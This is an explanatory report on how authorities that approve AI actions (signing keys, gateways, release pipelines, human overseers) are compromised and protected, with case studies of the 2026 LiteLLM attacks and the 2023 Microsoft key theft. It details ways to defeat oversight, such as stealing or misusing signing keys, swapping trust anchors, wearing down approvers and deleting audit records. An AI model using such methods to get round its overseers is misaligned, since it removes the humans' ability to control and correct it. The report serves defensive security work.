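# Single points of trust in AI oversight: how authorisation authorities are compromised and how they are protected

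## What an authorisation authority does, and why its compromise defeats every check that relies on it

An authorisation authority is a party or system whose approval others accept as permission to act. Examples include a passport office and the server that decides which badges open an office door. In computing, the approval is usually a digital signature or a token (a short piece of data that works like a ticket). Programs that receive it check that it is genuine and then do what it permits. They do not review the decision behind it, because the authority exists so that they do not have to.

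Oversight of artificial intelligence now relies on a small number of such authorities. Some servers issue credentials to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. Gateways decide which requests reach a model. Developers sign the models and software they release, and keys inside AI chips sign statements about what the chip is running. These arrangements save a lot of work because thousands of programs can rely on one careful decision. But an attacker who takes over the authority does not need to defeat the programs that rely on it, because their checks will still run and pass.

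### Authority, requester and relying party

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, but requires a signed approval for every payment. The agent is the requester. It has no access to the bank account, so it submits a request to pay a printing firm $900. The authority is an approval service, which checks the request against the company's spending rules or sends it to a manager, and signs it if the request follows the rules or the manager approves it. The relying party is the program that moves the money. It has no copy of the spending rules, so it can only check the signature before paying.

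Real systems of this kind are being developed. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an open protocol from Google, uses signed "mandates". A checkout mandate records what the user wants to buy, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. Each starts open, with only limits such as a budget, and becomes closed when it is tied to one finalised purchase. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, reports that AP2 has been contributed to the alliance along with Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google. Existing payment systems assume that a human is present at the checkout. For purchases made without one, the two contributions are meant to give merchants, card networks and banks evidence of what the user approved.

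### What a valid signature proves

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard for signatures, sets out the usual procedure. The approval service holds two matching keys. It keeps the private key (the signing key) secret and shares the public key freely. To sign an approval, its software runs the text through a hash function, which condenses any message into a short digest of fixed length and produces a different digest if even a comma changes. The software then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The payment program receives the text and the signature, recomputes the digest and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If the agent has changed $900 to $9,000 after signing, the check fails.

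The text also needs a date and a serial number, because a signature stays valid after use and the agent could otherwise present the same approval twice. Ma and Schmid (2026) tested *SecureClaw*, a system that checks an AI agent's actions for approval, with four attacks on a payment: raising $100 to $10,000, redirecting the money, forging the approval and replaying an old one. All four succeeded with the check switched off. Switching it on blocked them all and still let the legitimate payment through, so the check is useful against a misbehaving agent.

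Guessing the private key is infeasible. In *Governable AI*, a proposal for controlling AI systems by cryptographic means, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) calculated that searching for a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years, even if each of the world's 8 billion people ran a 128-core computer at 3 GHz that tried one key per clock cycle. A sensible attacker would therefore target whoever holds the key.

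The payment program also has to know whose public key it has. NIST points out that anyone with a mathematically sound pair of keys can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The remedy is usually a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that binds a public key to its owner's name. A higher CA may certify that CA's own key, and so on, forming a chain of trust. The chain ends at a trust anchor, a public key that the relying party accepts without further proof, often because it came with the software. The chain has no higher authority that could expose the anchor's misuse.

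The guarantee is therefore narrower than it looks. When a signature verifies, the mathematics establishes that somebody able to use the private key matching this public key signed exactly this text. To get from there to "the authority approved this payment", three more things have to be true:

- Secret key: nobody but the authority can use the private key.
- Honest process: the authority signs only what it has really examined and approved under its rules.
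- Right public key: the key that the payment program uses for its test belongs to the authority.

NIST's standard similarly uses "verification" for the mathematical test alone and "validation" for the test plus assurances about the key and its owner. The standard does not address whether the owner had good reasons for signing.

If any one of the three conditions fails, the result can be a false approval that looks valid. A thief who has copied the signing key can sign the instruction "pay $90,000 to this account" and send it to the payment program. The program will accept it, because a signature made with a stolen key can't be distinguished from any other. The authority may not notice the theft, since copying a key leaves the original in place. The thief could also be whoever generated the key. NIST warns that if another party generates the key pair on the owner's behalf, the owner has to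 trust that party not to pose as the owner later.

An attacker who can corrupt the approval process doesn't need to steal the authority's signing key. They can edit the spending rules, bribe a manager, or make the approval screen show one payment while the software signs another. The authority then signs a fraudulent request with its real key, so the signature is technically genuine.

An attacker who gets into the payment program's settings can bypass the authority by replacing its public key with their own. They can then approve whatever they like, and the authority's records won't show these approvals because it didn't issue them. The authority's own approvals would now fail, which somebody would probably notice within the hour. The attacker can avoid this by adding their key alongside the old one instead of replacing it.

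Adding more checkers does not help in any of these cases, because ten programs that test the same signature against the same public key will all return the same result. Checks that use evidence from outside the chain do help, such as a spending limit that the payment program enforces by itself, or a second approver who got the facts by another route.

### One authority against a thousand

Splitting one authority into many does not change the average loss if each is as likely to be compromised as the original. Suppose the company replaced its approval service with 1,000 separate checkpoints, each in charge of a thousandth of its payments, and an attacker had a 1% chance of taking over any given checkpoint in a year, independently of the rest. The company would lose an average of ten checkpoints a year, and with them 1% of its payments. With a single approval service and the same 1% chance,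 the average loss would also be 1% of payments.

The two designs differ in the spread around that average. With a thousand checkpoints, the share lost has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), about 0.3 percentage points. The chance of losing more than 30 checkpoints is below one in ten million, and the chance of losing them all is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. With a single authority, the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), about 10 percentage points. The company loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and loses control of every payment at once in the remaining year.

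This assumes that the checkpoints fail independently, but a thousand checkpoints that all run the same software do not. If half of each one's 1% risk comes from a shared component, the chance of losing everything goes back up to about 0.5%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several protections together.

The calculation also assumes that each checkpoint can approve only its own thousandth of the payments. If any checkpoint could approve any payment, an attacker would need to compromise only one. The chance that at least one of a thousand is compromised is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%, compared with 1% for a single authority. Designers who split authority must therefore also limit what each part can approve. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a scheme for agents that work across company borders, gives each organisation its own CA, so an attacker who captures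 one CA can issue certificates only for that organisation's agents.

A single authority is also easier to protect. A company can afford a locked room, a round-the-clock team and a thorough audit for one authority, but not for a thousand. If the extra care cuts the yearly risk of compromise from 1% to 0.05%, the average loss falls twentyfold. Correction is easier too, because there is only one rule to fix and one key to withdraw. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of credentials for AI agents, lists weaknesses from both too much and too little centralisation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. When all tools sit behind one MCP server, whoever compromises the server gains the permissions of every tool. But the record of what agents did is scattered across separate tool logs, so nobody can easily trace a user's request to the calls that followed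 from it, a problem that centralising the records would fix.

The better arrangement depends mostly on whether one could recover from a total loss. A firm might reasonably accept, and perhaps insure against, a one-in-2,000 chance of a very bad year for supplier payments. The same odds seem harder to accept for a key that controls which AI systems may run.

### Where AI oversight has such authorities today

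Authorities of this kind already sit at several points between an AI system and the world:

- AI gateways sit between users or agents and the models, hold the credentials and apply the rules.
- Identity providers issue the tokens that agents carry. According to *NostrAgent* (2026), OAuth 2.1 remains the standard way to authorise an agent, and its tokens come from a central provider. SAGA, which the same paper rates as the strongest of the centralised governance designs, has machine-checked proofs of its secrecy and authentication properties and still needs one provider as its sole root of trust. (NostrAgent is a decentralised rival to both, so it has an interest in the point.)
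- Tool servers, such as those that speak MCP, open many tools to an agent after a single login.
- Developers' signing keys tell users which models and software updates are genuine.
- Keys inside AI chips sign attestations, statements about what a device is and what software it is running, and some proposals would have chips demand a signed licence before they work.
- Human overseers approve an AI system's actions or stop it.

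*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a signed, revocable certificate that licenses an AI system to operate in a given place and for a given purpose. Hospitals, insurers and regulators would query it before letting the system run. Saparning presents it as a commercial strength that every major deployment would flow through "a single scoring and authorisation layer". The proposal includes logs, expiry dates and several bodies with the power to revoke. Its chapter on failure modes covers gamed metrics, forged evidence, models that drift after approval and cascading failures, but not theft of the certifier's own signing key. That seems a serious omission for a design with a single central layer.

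### Routes in, and four protections

Attackers reach an authority by three main routes. In a supply-chain compromise, they tamper with something the authority gets from others, such as a software library, an update or a piece of hardware. In an insider compromise, a person with legitimate access misuses it out of malice, for money or under threat. In an infrastructure compromise, outsiders break into the servers, networks or accounts on which the authority runs. Attackers often combine these routes. For example, they may use a malicious library only to steal a server password. Each route can break any of the three conditions. A malicious library in the approval service can copy the key or alter the decisions, and the same library in the payment program can replace the public key.

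Four protections recur in what follows.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates the signing key and uses it internally, so an intruder on the server cannot copy the key. The intruder may still be able to send the device data to sign.

Multi-party signing splits the power to approve among n key holders and requires k of them to act together. With a threshold of three out of five, a thief must steal three keys and a briber must win over three people, unless the holders all depend on the same screen or supplier.

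A tamper-evident log records each approval so that anyone who later changes or removes an entry leaves a detectable trace. It prevents nothing by itself, and it works only if somebody reads it. It can also depend on a key of its own. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* acknowledges that an attacker with an organisation's logging key could build an alternative history that passes every check, and suggests independent witnesses or hardware-protected keys as a remedy.

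Key rotation means replacing the signing key on a schedule, or immediately after a compromise, and making relying parties reject the old one. This limits how long a stolen key stays useful, but an attacker who still has access can steal the next key as well.

An HSM mainly helps keep the key secret and does little to protect the integrity of the process. Multi-party signing helps with both. None of the four measures helps much if a payment program has the wrong public key, because that depends on how the relying party receives and stores its trust anchors.

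### How recent designs state their dependence

Every system that checks approvals has to trust something, and Ma and Schmid are unusually thorough in identifying what their system, SecureClaw, trusts. SecureClaw treats the agent's runtime, the part driven by the language model, as hostile from the start. A gateway keeps sensitive data away from the runtime and writes out each proposed action in full. A policy engine approves or refuses the action. An executor, the only component that can call outside services, checks the approval against the exact request and then acts. In the payment example, the policy engine is the authority and the executor is the relying party.

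They prove a bound on what a hostile runtime can achieve. The attacker wins by getting the executor to accept an action that nobody approved, one that has changed since its approval, or one that has already run, and

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ (advantage in forging an authentication code) + (chance that two different requests share a digest).

Both terms are negligible with standard cryptography. In the tests the executor refused all 25 attacks that it faced and accepted all four legitimate requests. But the bound has no term for a dishonest policy engine or a stolen key, because the theorem takes the trusted components as given. An appendix sets out what happens when that assumption fails:

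| Component under the attacker's control | What no longer holds |
|---|---|
| Runtime | Neither core guarantee fails; the attacker gets only what the policy and the data summaries already allow |
| Gateway | Secrecy of the data that the agent reads; requests for approval may also misdescribe the action |
| Data store | Secrecy of the stored data, and possibly the link between a reference and the right record |
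| Policy engine | Authorisation, if it approves forbidden requests |
| One of two policy evaluators (optional version) | Assurance that authorisations are correct |
| Executor | Authorisation, completely, and possibly the secrecy of the data it handles |

The row about two evaluators describes a version that splits the policy engine between two servers so that neither sees the full request. This improves privacy but, unlike multi-party signing, makes approvals less secure. A single malicious evaluator can submit a wrong result with a valid code attached, so an attacker now has two places to corrupt a decision. Splitting an authority makes it safer only if the approval needs every part, or a threshold of parts, to be honest. Ma and Schmid conclude that SecureClaw reduces trust in the runtime but does not eliminate trust, and they recommend hardening, isolated keys and independent monitoring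 for the components that remain.

Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper*, describes a directory through which AI agents find and verify one another. A service called the Root signs a record for every agent or tool that it accepts. A compromised Root can issue records that appear valid, and ordinary signature checks cannot detect them "because the affected authority is itself a trust anchor". A committee above the Root provides partial protection. It decides which registrars and search services may operate, and each of these needs both the committee's current approval and a credential from the Root, so a stolen Root key should not be enough to bring in a false registrar. But accepting an ordinary agent depends on the Root's signature, and the committee's system does not handle replacement of the Root's keys. Xu lists protected keys, audit logs, revocation and recovery procedures as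 ways to reduce the risk, and leaves cross-checks between separate domains to a later version.

*Governable AI* is the most ambitious of the three designs and depends most heavily on its assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume an AI of unlimited intelligence that tries to cause a catastrophe. They place a simple module between the AI and the machinery to check every command against signed rules, and they prove that only acceptable commands get through. The proof holds provided that "secret keys are not leaked", and the paper also assumes that the AI can attack only through software and networks. It lists a leaked signing key as one of nine attack paths and counts it as blocked, because the key never leaves a chip inside a USB device that the signer carries.

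That deals with copying, but the chip only receives a hash and returns a signature, so it can't tell a good rule from a disastrous one. The formal argument shows that whoever signed the rules used the official key. It doesn't cover who was holding the USB device or why they signed. None of the nine paths involves someone bribing, threatening or persuading a signer, though an AI of unlimited intelligence would presumably be good at persuasion. Wang and colleagues make signing by M of N people optional, but given their own threat model, it ought to be compulsory.

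*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers permissions that a system rechecks while the agent is working. The paper states that its evaluation does not cover compromise of the trust anchors, including stolen credentials and forged delegations. That is a fair limit for an experiment, but it means the results only describe how the scheme behaves when the authority has not been compromised.

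### The people who approve

The authority, or its last step, is often a person. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and most of the debate has been about whether people do it well. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, ask what happens when someone attacks the overseers. They treat oversight as an attack surface, the set of points where an attacker could get in.

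Ditz and colleagues start from four requirements from earlier research. An overseer needs epistemic access (enough knowledge of what the system is doing), causal power (the ability to change it), self-control (command of their own actions) and fitting intentions (the will to do the job properly). A manager who approves the agent's payments has to see the true amount, be able to stop the money by refusing, be free of threats and exhaustion, and not be in the pay of the printing firm. Ditz and colleagues then match eleven kinds of attack to the requirement each undermines. Bribery destroys fitting intentions and coercion destroys self-control. Flooding the network with traffic removes causal power while the AI system keeps running. An insider can damage everything except self-control.

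Some of the combinations are worse than their labels suggest, because they make the approvals of an honest and competent person meaningless. An attacker who controls the connection between overseer and system can alter the overseer's commands and send back false confirmations, so that the overseer believes they are in charge. Someone who has tampered with a model's training data can make it produce a stream of trivial confirmation requests, which wear the overseer down until they approve a bad one. In both cases the honest-process condition fails even though no one in the process is dishonest.

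Ditz and colleagues' analysis is conceptual and includes no experiments. They describe their lists as incomplete and leave testing how well the defences work to later research. They propose seven defences: network management, intrusion detection, encryption, transparency, governance and audits, red teaming (hired attackers who look for weaknesses) and training. Their table lists only training and transparency against bribery and coercion, which seems too little for an approver who can move a lot of money with a single signature. None of the seven is a requirement that a second person approve.

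## The LiteLLM compromises of 2026: an AI gateway attacked through its own release process

LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway, required a second approval before it released new software. In October 2026 an attacker met that requirement with two stolen tokens. LiteLLM's release system then built, signed and published a version that stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed it. This was LiteLLM's second compromise that year, after one in March.

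### What an AI gateway does

AI model providers bill each customer's account, and a program identifies its account by sending a provider key, a long secret string. Suppose a firm has 20 teams that each use models from three providers. If every team has its own keys, the firm has 60 keys scattered through its programs and no easy way to see what each team spends. With a gateway, the firm can keep three provider keys in one place and give each team a key that works only at the gateway.

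A team's program sends its request to the gateway with the team's key. The gateway checks that the team may use the requested model and has money left in its budget. It runs any filters (guardrails), which might, for instance, block a request containing a patient's name. Then it attaches the provider's key, forwards the request and logs who asked and what it cost. The same server can control agents' access to tools. LiteLLM gives the example of a finance agent shared by several business units, where the gateway tracks which unit each request comes from and applies that unit's permissions and budget.

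Much of LiteLLM's appeal is convenience. It translates requests for more than 100 models into one standard format, so a team can change models without rewriting its program. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes teams that use it to put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and local models behind a single interface. A gateway's filters and logs cover only the traffic that passes through it, so an organisation that relies on them for oversight has good reason to close every other route to a model.

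The gateway is therefore an authorisation authority, and the model provider is its relying party. The provider sees a valid key and cannot tell which team or intruder sent the request. The Korean article *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) points out that the provider keys sit together in the gateway's database, so one breached server exposes every account it calls. The potential reach is wide, because LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments, according to *Three's a Crowd* (2026) by the cloud security company Wiz.

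Gateways also have ordinary bugs. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that its logs of filter results could include callers' credentials in plain text, where administrators with access to the spending logs could read them. In April it announced a fix for a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys. But in the attacks of March and October, customers installed the malicious code themselves as an update, so the attackers didn't need to break into any customer's gateway.

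Most organisations that run LiteLLM get it from PyPI, the public library of Python software, or as a ready-to-run Docker image. LiteLLM produces both with a release pipeline, an automated system that takes the source code from GitHub (a site where developers store and review code), builds the software and uploads it. Few users read the code before installing it. They trust it because it comes from LiteLLM, so the pipeline has authority over a great many LiteLLM gateways, each of which is a smaller authority itself.

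### March 2026: a security scanner with access to the release keys

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, 13 minutes apart. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces them to a stolen token that allowed uploads in LiteLLM's name. The token had leaked through Trivy, a tool that scans software for known security holes.

LiteLLM's build system ran the Trivy scanner automatically, and LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* describes two weaknesses in this setup. The build was not tied to a fixed version of Trivy, so it ran a copy that attackers had tampered with. The scanning step could also read the long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which it did not need. SOCRadar, a security company, traces the attack further back to a single credential that was rotated but not fully revoked.

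With the token, the attackers could upload directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. SOCRadar lists the official Docker image, LiteLLM's hosted service and copies installed from GitHub as unaffected.

A flaw in the malware led to its discovery at 11:48 UTC, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. The flaw made the malware multiply until it crashed a system at FutureSearch, whose researchers then investigated. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public report with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". They also exposed 70 private code repositories within minutes, according to Proulx's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026).

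On 11 August, five months after the compromises, the security company CloudSEK published a reconstruction of who might have lost credentials, using stolen data that the attackers had left in public. paddo (2026), in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, reports that the reconstruction covers more than 2,500 organisations, and that press coverage has named NVIDIA, Samsung, Siemens, FedEx and the London Stock Exchange Group among them. A company's presence in the data doesn't prove that anyone broke into its systems, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes only that the releases "may have exposed" credentials.

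The other figures are less reliable. paddo counts about 434,000 build pipelines, while SOCRadar uses the same number for files from such pipelines, which would be a much smaller loss. The timings are also hard to reconcile. paddo says the malicious software was available for about forty minutes, but Integrity360 says it was discovered 69 minutes after the first upload.

LiteLLM replaced the affected keys within three days. On 30 March it published a clean version through a rebuilt pipeline, which has isolated environments and stronger checks, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM also moved releases into a separate repository and stopped using long-lived publishing credentials. Under "trusted publishing", PyPI accepts a package only from a named automated workflow that proves its identity for each upload, so there is no stored upload token for a scanner to steal.

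Mozilla.ai, which makes a rival to LiteLLM, uses the same method. An intruder does not need an upload token to publish a malicious package if the stolen developer account can change the workflow. Mozilla.ai's article *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) therefore overstated the protection when it claimed that, with this method, a compromised developer account cannot publish a malicious package.

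### October 2026: from a leaked key to a signed release

The fullest account of the second attack is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by two LiteLLM employees (Jensen and Wang, 2026). On 27 May LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system through which AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. The master key is a secret, like a password, that opens the whole system. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the file and recognised that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but it never revoked the master key.

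On 10 October, 136 days later, an intruder used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do. The intruder used it to run jobs in LiteLLM's build system that collected more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers who maintained the project. The intruder also got into several other internal systems, looking mainly for keys to AI models.

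The intruder's next step was to make the pipeline take its source code from a lookalike repository, whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. They first submitted this as a normal change, but the release repository had a very restricted list of approvers and they couldn't get it accepted. So they used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives most of the times for 21 October:

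| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The intruder overrides the restrictions and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious Docker images follow |
| 11:53 | The intruder deletes the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of it |
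| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

PyPI acted an hour and 44 minutes after publication. The Docker images stayed up almost an hour longer because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry. Limiting such access to a few people is sensible, but it slows the response when they are all asleep.

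The attackers bypassed the release pipeline in March but used it in October, so the malicious release carried LiteLLM's real signature and would have passed a signature check. They didn't need to steal the signing key because they had taken over the process that controlled which releases were signed.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's estimate that users downloaded the package about 49,000 times. Many such downloads come from automated systems, so the number of victims is probably lower. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM, and collected cloud passwords and the provider keys in the gateway's database. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. Criminals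 use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release. Customers of LiteLLM's private enterprise version were unaffected.

### The approval rule that two stolen tokens satisfied

Normally, an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and an account locked to a physical device in the company's office approves it. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

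The relaxed rule would have provided two-person control if two honest engineers had each used their own account. But GitHub can only check accounts, not who is using them. After a user passes two-step login, GitHub issues a token of the kind stolen here and doesn't require the second step again, even before sensitive changes. Anyone holding two engineers' tokens could therefore meet the two-person requirement alone.

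The second approval also added little work for the attacker. The same build system could access both tokens, and according to The Hacker News the intruder launched the jobs to collect them within about a minute on 10 October. A second approver adds protection only if compromising them is a separate task. The office device would have met that condition much better, because a remote attacker could copy every token in the build system and still not have the device.

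Jensen and Wang concede that the original rule might not have stopped the attack, because someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed it. They think the intruder used separate tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log, so the rule might at least have forced the intruder to leave more of them. That offers little reassurance, though, because the intruder had already switched off the restrictions on the release repository, and LiteLLM became aware of the attack only after the malicious version was out.

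The stronger design would prevent the GitHub owner's account, which can edit the approval rule, from bypassing the device's approval. The device would hold its own signing key, and users' computers would refuse any release without that key's signature. An intruder could then change every setting in GitHub and still be unable to produce a release that those computers would accept.

In its first public notice, on the day of the attack, LiteLLM said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". It later added a warning that parts of the notice were inaccurate or incomplete. The chain that Jensen and Wang describe makes it hard to call the controls independent, because they had a common point of failure. The owner's token led to the two engineers' tokens and could also switch off the repository's restrictions.

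### Revocation, narrow permissions and records

Revoking the master key in May would have taken little effort and blocked this route at its first step. LiteLLM knew that the key needed revoking but did not follow through. Overwriting the file did nothing about copies that others might already have made. A simple safeguard is to try the old key after every leak and keep the incident open until the key no longer works. If SOCRadar is right about the origin of the March attack, that check might have prevented both incidents.

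Narrow permissions would have limited the damage even with the master key still valid. The Agent Platform, an experimental system for AI agents, needed to propose code changes. If its token had allowed only this, the intruder could have proposed malicious changes, but a reviewer would still have had to accept them. Instead, the platform held a credential that could override every reviewer. The March attack involved the same mistake, since the scanner could read credentials unrelated to scanning. LiteLLM had fixed that case in its release pipeline but left a worse one in the Agent Platform, which few people would have thought of as part of the release process.

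The intruder also deleted the runs that had collected the engineers' tokens on 10 October, minutes after using them, and the records of the release runs on 21 October. Enough evidence survived elsewhere for LiteLLM to reconstruct the sequence, but this would have been easier with a copy of each record in a separate system that the GitHub owner could not alter. An alarm on deletions would have been more valuable, because the first deletions came eleven days before the malicious release. In both incidents, the earliest known discovery came from outside the company.

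### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

LiteLLM responded first by locking its public registries, removing every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was confident in, and treating every credential it owned as stolen. Jensen and Wang wrote that the company was revoking every token on every internal system and supplier's platform, including those with no sign of theft. Revoking them all seems right, given how much trouble a single missed revocation had caused.

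Other changes followed over the next month. On 2 November LiteLLM announced a new release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, which receives fixes for longer. This could matter because pressure to release often was the reason for relaxing the approval rule. On 12 November it opened a private registry that gives customers fixes for the most severe flaws before they are public, on the grounds that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into an attack. The security firm Trail of Bits also reviewed the code in a programme run with OpenAI, and LiteLLM began releasing the resulting fixes in late November. These last two measures address flaws in the gateway's code, and such flaws played no known part in the October attack.

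LiteLLM also replaced the signing key for its Docker images on 23 October. Since 15 November it has signed releases without a stored key, using a short-lived certificate that names the workflow responsible, so there is no long-lived signing key for an intruder to copy. But under the instructions in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), from early December, users check that the signature came from the release workflow in LiteLLM's release repository. The intruder took control of that repository in October, so if the attack were repeated, the resulting signature would presumably pass the new check too.

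## The stolen Microsoft signing key of 2023: why keys are replaced on a schedule

In 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft had no warning that the key had leaked, unlike LiteLLM, which knew in May 2026 that its master key had. Microsoft had created the signing key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but its mail servers still accepted it more than two years later. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel drawn from government and industry. The review concludes that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and describes the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, as affiliated with the Chinese government.

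### How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

When someone signs in to Microsoft's webmail, an identity service checks who they are and issues a token signed with its key. The mail server verifies the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who holds the signing key can therefore make a token for any user without knowing a password.

Microsoft ran two identity services with separate keys. One handled consumer accounts such as Hotmail, and the other, now called Entra ID, handled business and government accounts. The stolen key belonged to the consumer service and should have opened only personal mailboxes.

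Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why the stolen consumer key could also be used to open business mailboxes. In 2018 Microsoft began to publish the public keys of its consumer and business services in one place, for applications that served both kinds of customer. These applications had to check that a token's signature matched a published key and that the key came from the right service for the account. Microsoft's software library did only the first check. When the mail system switched to the common list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library did both. From then on, the system accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for business mailboxes.

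Two of the three conditions for a valid signature had failed, because the key was no longer secret and the mail server was checking business tokens against a key that did not belong to the business authority. These failures gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The Board found that without the validation error, the intrusion would not have reached any government department or company.

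### Who was affected, and who noticed

The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group stole about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. The Board gives no total for all victims, and the number taken from British organisations is unknown. The group could have opened far more mailboxes, and Microsoft thinks the group held back to avoid detection.

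Every signature check passed during the intrusion. The State Department detected it with a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a program opens messages in a mailbox. Microsoft supplied this log only with a more expensive licence, which the department had bought. The department had also written its own alarm rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which went off on 16 June 2023. The rule had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

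Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. Ten days passed before it found that the intruders were using tokens that it had never issued, signed with its own key. (The Board also writes that Microsoft revoked the key on 24 June, two days before that discovery, and the two dates are hard to reconcile.)

The Commerce Department had not bought the better licence and learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging, but this recorded only activity from that day on. The Board recommended that cloud companies stop charging for security logs and keep them for at least six months.

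The key's age did help the investigators. Microsoft's systems were no longer supposed to sign anything with it, so after the discovery they could treat every new token signed with it as a forgery. An alarm on any use of a supposedly inactive key would probably have exposed the intrusion much earlier, and without a customer's help.

### A theft that nobody has explained

In September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had probably found how the key was stolen. When the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, it produced a snapshot of the computer's memory, which contained the signing key because of a software fault. Staff then moved the snapshot to a network connected to the internet, where Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the snapshot.

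Six months later, Microsoft added a correction to the same page, saying that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It still thinks that an operational error let the key out and that the intruders obtained it through the engineer's account. This remains a hypothesis, because the logs that might have confirmed or refuted it no longer exist. The Board reports that Microsoft considered 46 explanations, including an insider who stole the key at its creation and an adversary with a quantum computer. It also criticises Microsoft for leaving the first version uncorrected for months after realising that it was inaccurate.

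The Board regards the loss of a key by unknown means as far more serious than an ordinary loss, because the company can't tell whether the same method would still work. Microsoft also couldn't rule out that other keys had been stolen. Replacing keys on a schedule can cut off a thief whom nobody suspects, whereas revocation requires somebody to know that a key has been stolen.

### Why Microsoft had stopped replacing its keys

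Microsoft had automated key rotation in its business identity service and intended to do the same in its consumer service. Meanwhile, staff replaced the consumer keys infrequently and by hand. In 2021 this manual process contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft then stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. According to the Board, Microsoft had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were.

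The outage reflects a general conflict between rotation and availability. To replace a signing key without disturbing anyone, an authority has to do four things in order:

1. Create the new key and publish its public half.
2. Wait until every relying party has fetched the new public key.
3. Start signing with the new private key.
4. Wait until the last token signed with the old key has expired, then withdraw the old public key.

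If the authority starts signing with a new key too early, some relying parties will not recognise the key and will turn away honest users. If it withdraws the old key too early, users with older tokens lose access. An operations team hears about either mistake within minutes. But if the authority forgets to withdraw the old key, everything continues to work and nobody complains, so the team may never learn that it skipped a rotation.

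Microsoft's decision to stop rotating its keys after an outage is understandable, but the Board was right to call it troubling. The outage showed that the procedure was faulty, and Microsoft responded by giving up the protection that rotation provides. Rare manual rotations are also the riskiest kind, since staff get little practice and each rotation may break a program added since the last one. An automatic monthly rotation is fully tested twelve times a year. An authority that can't routinely replace a key without an outage will also struggle to replace one in an emergency, when it has hours instead of weeks. The managers of the domain name system's root key must also weigh the benefit of replacing it against the risk of an outage, with relying parties all over the internet.

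### The arithmetic of rotation

Suppose an authority replaces its key every T days, relying parties refuse the old key at once, and a thief copies the key at a random moment. If the theft falls on day t of the key's life, the thief has T − t days left. Every value of t between 0 and T is equally likely, so the average is

(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2.

A thief who steals a key at a random time can use it for 15 days on average if keys are replaced every 30 days, and for about two and a half years if they are replaced every five years. A thief who can choose the time will steal the key just after a replacement and have the full interval to use it.

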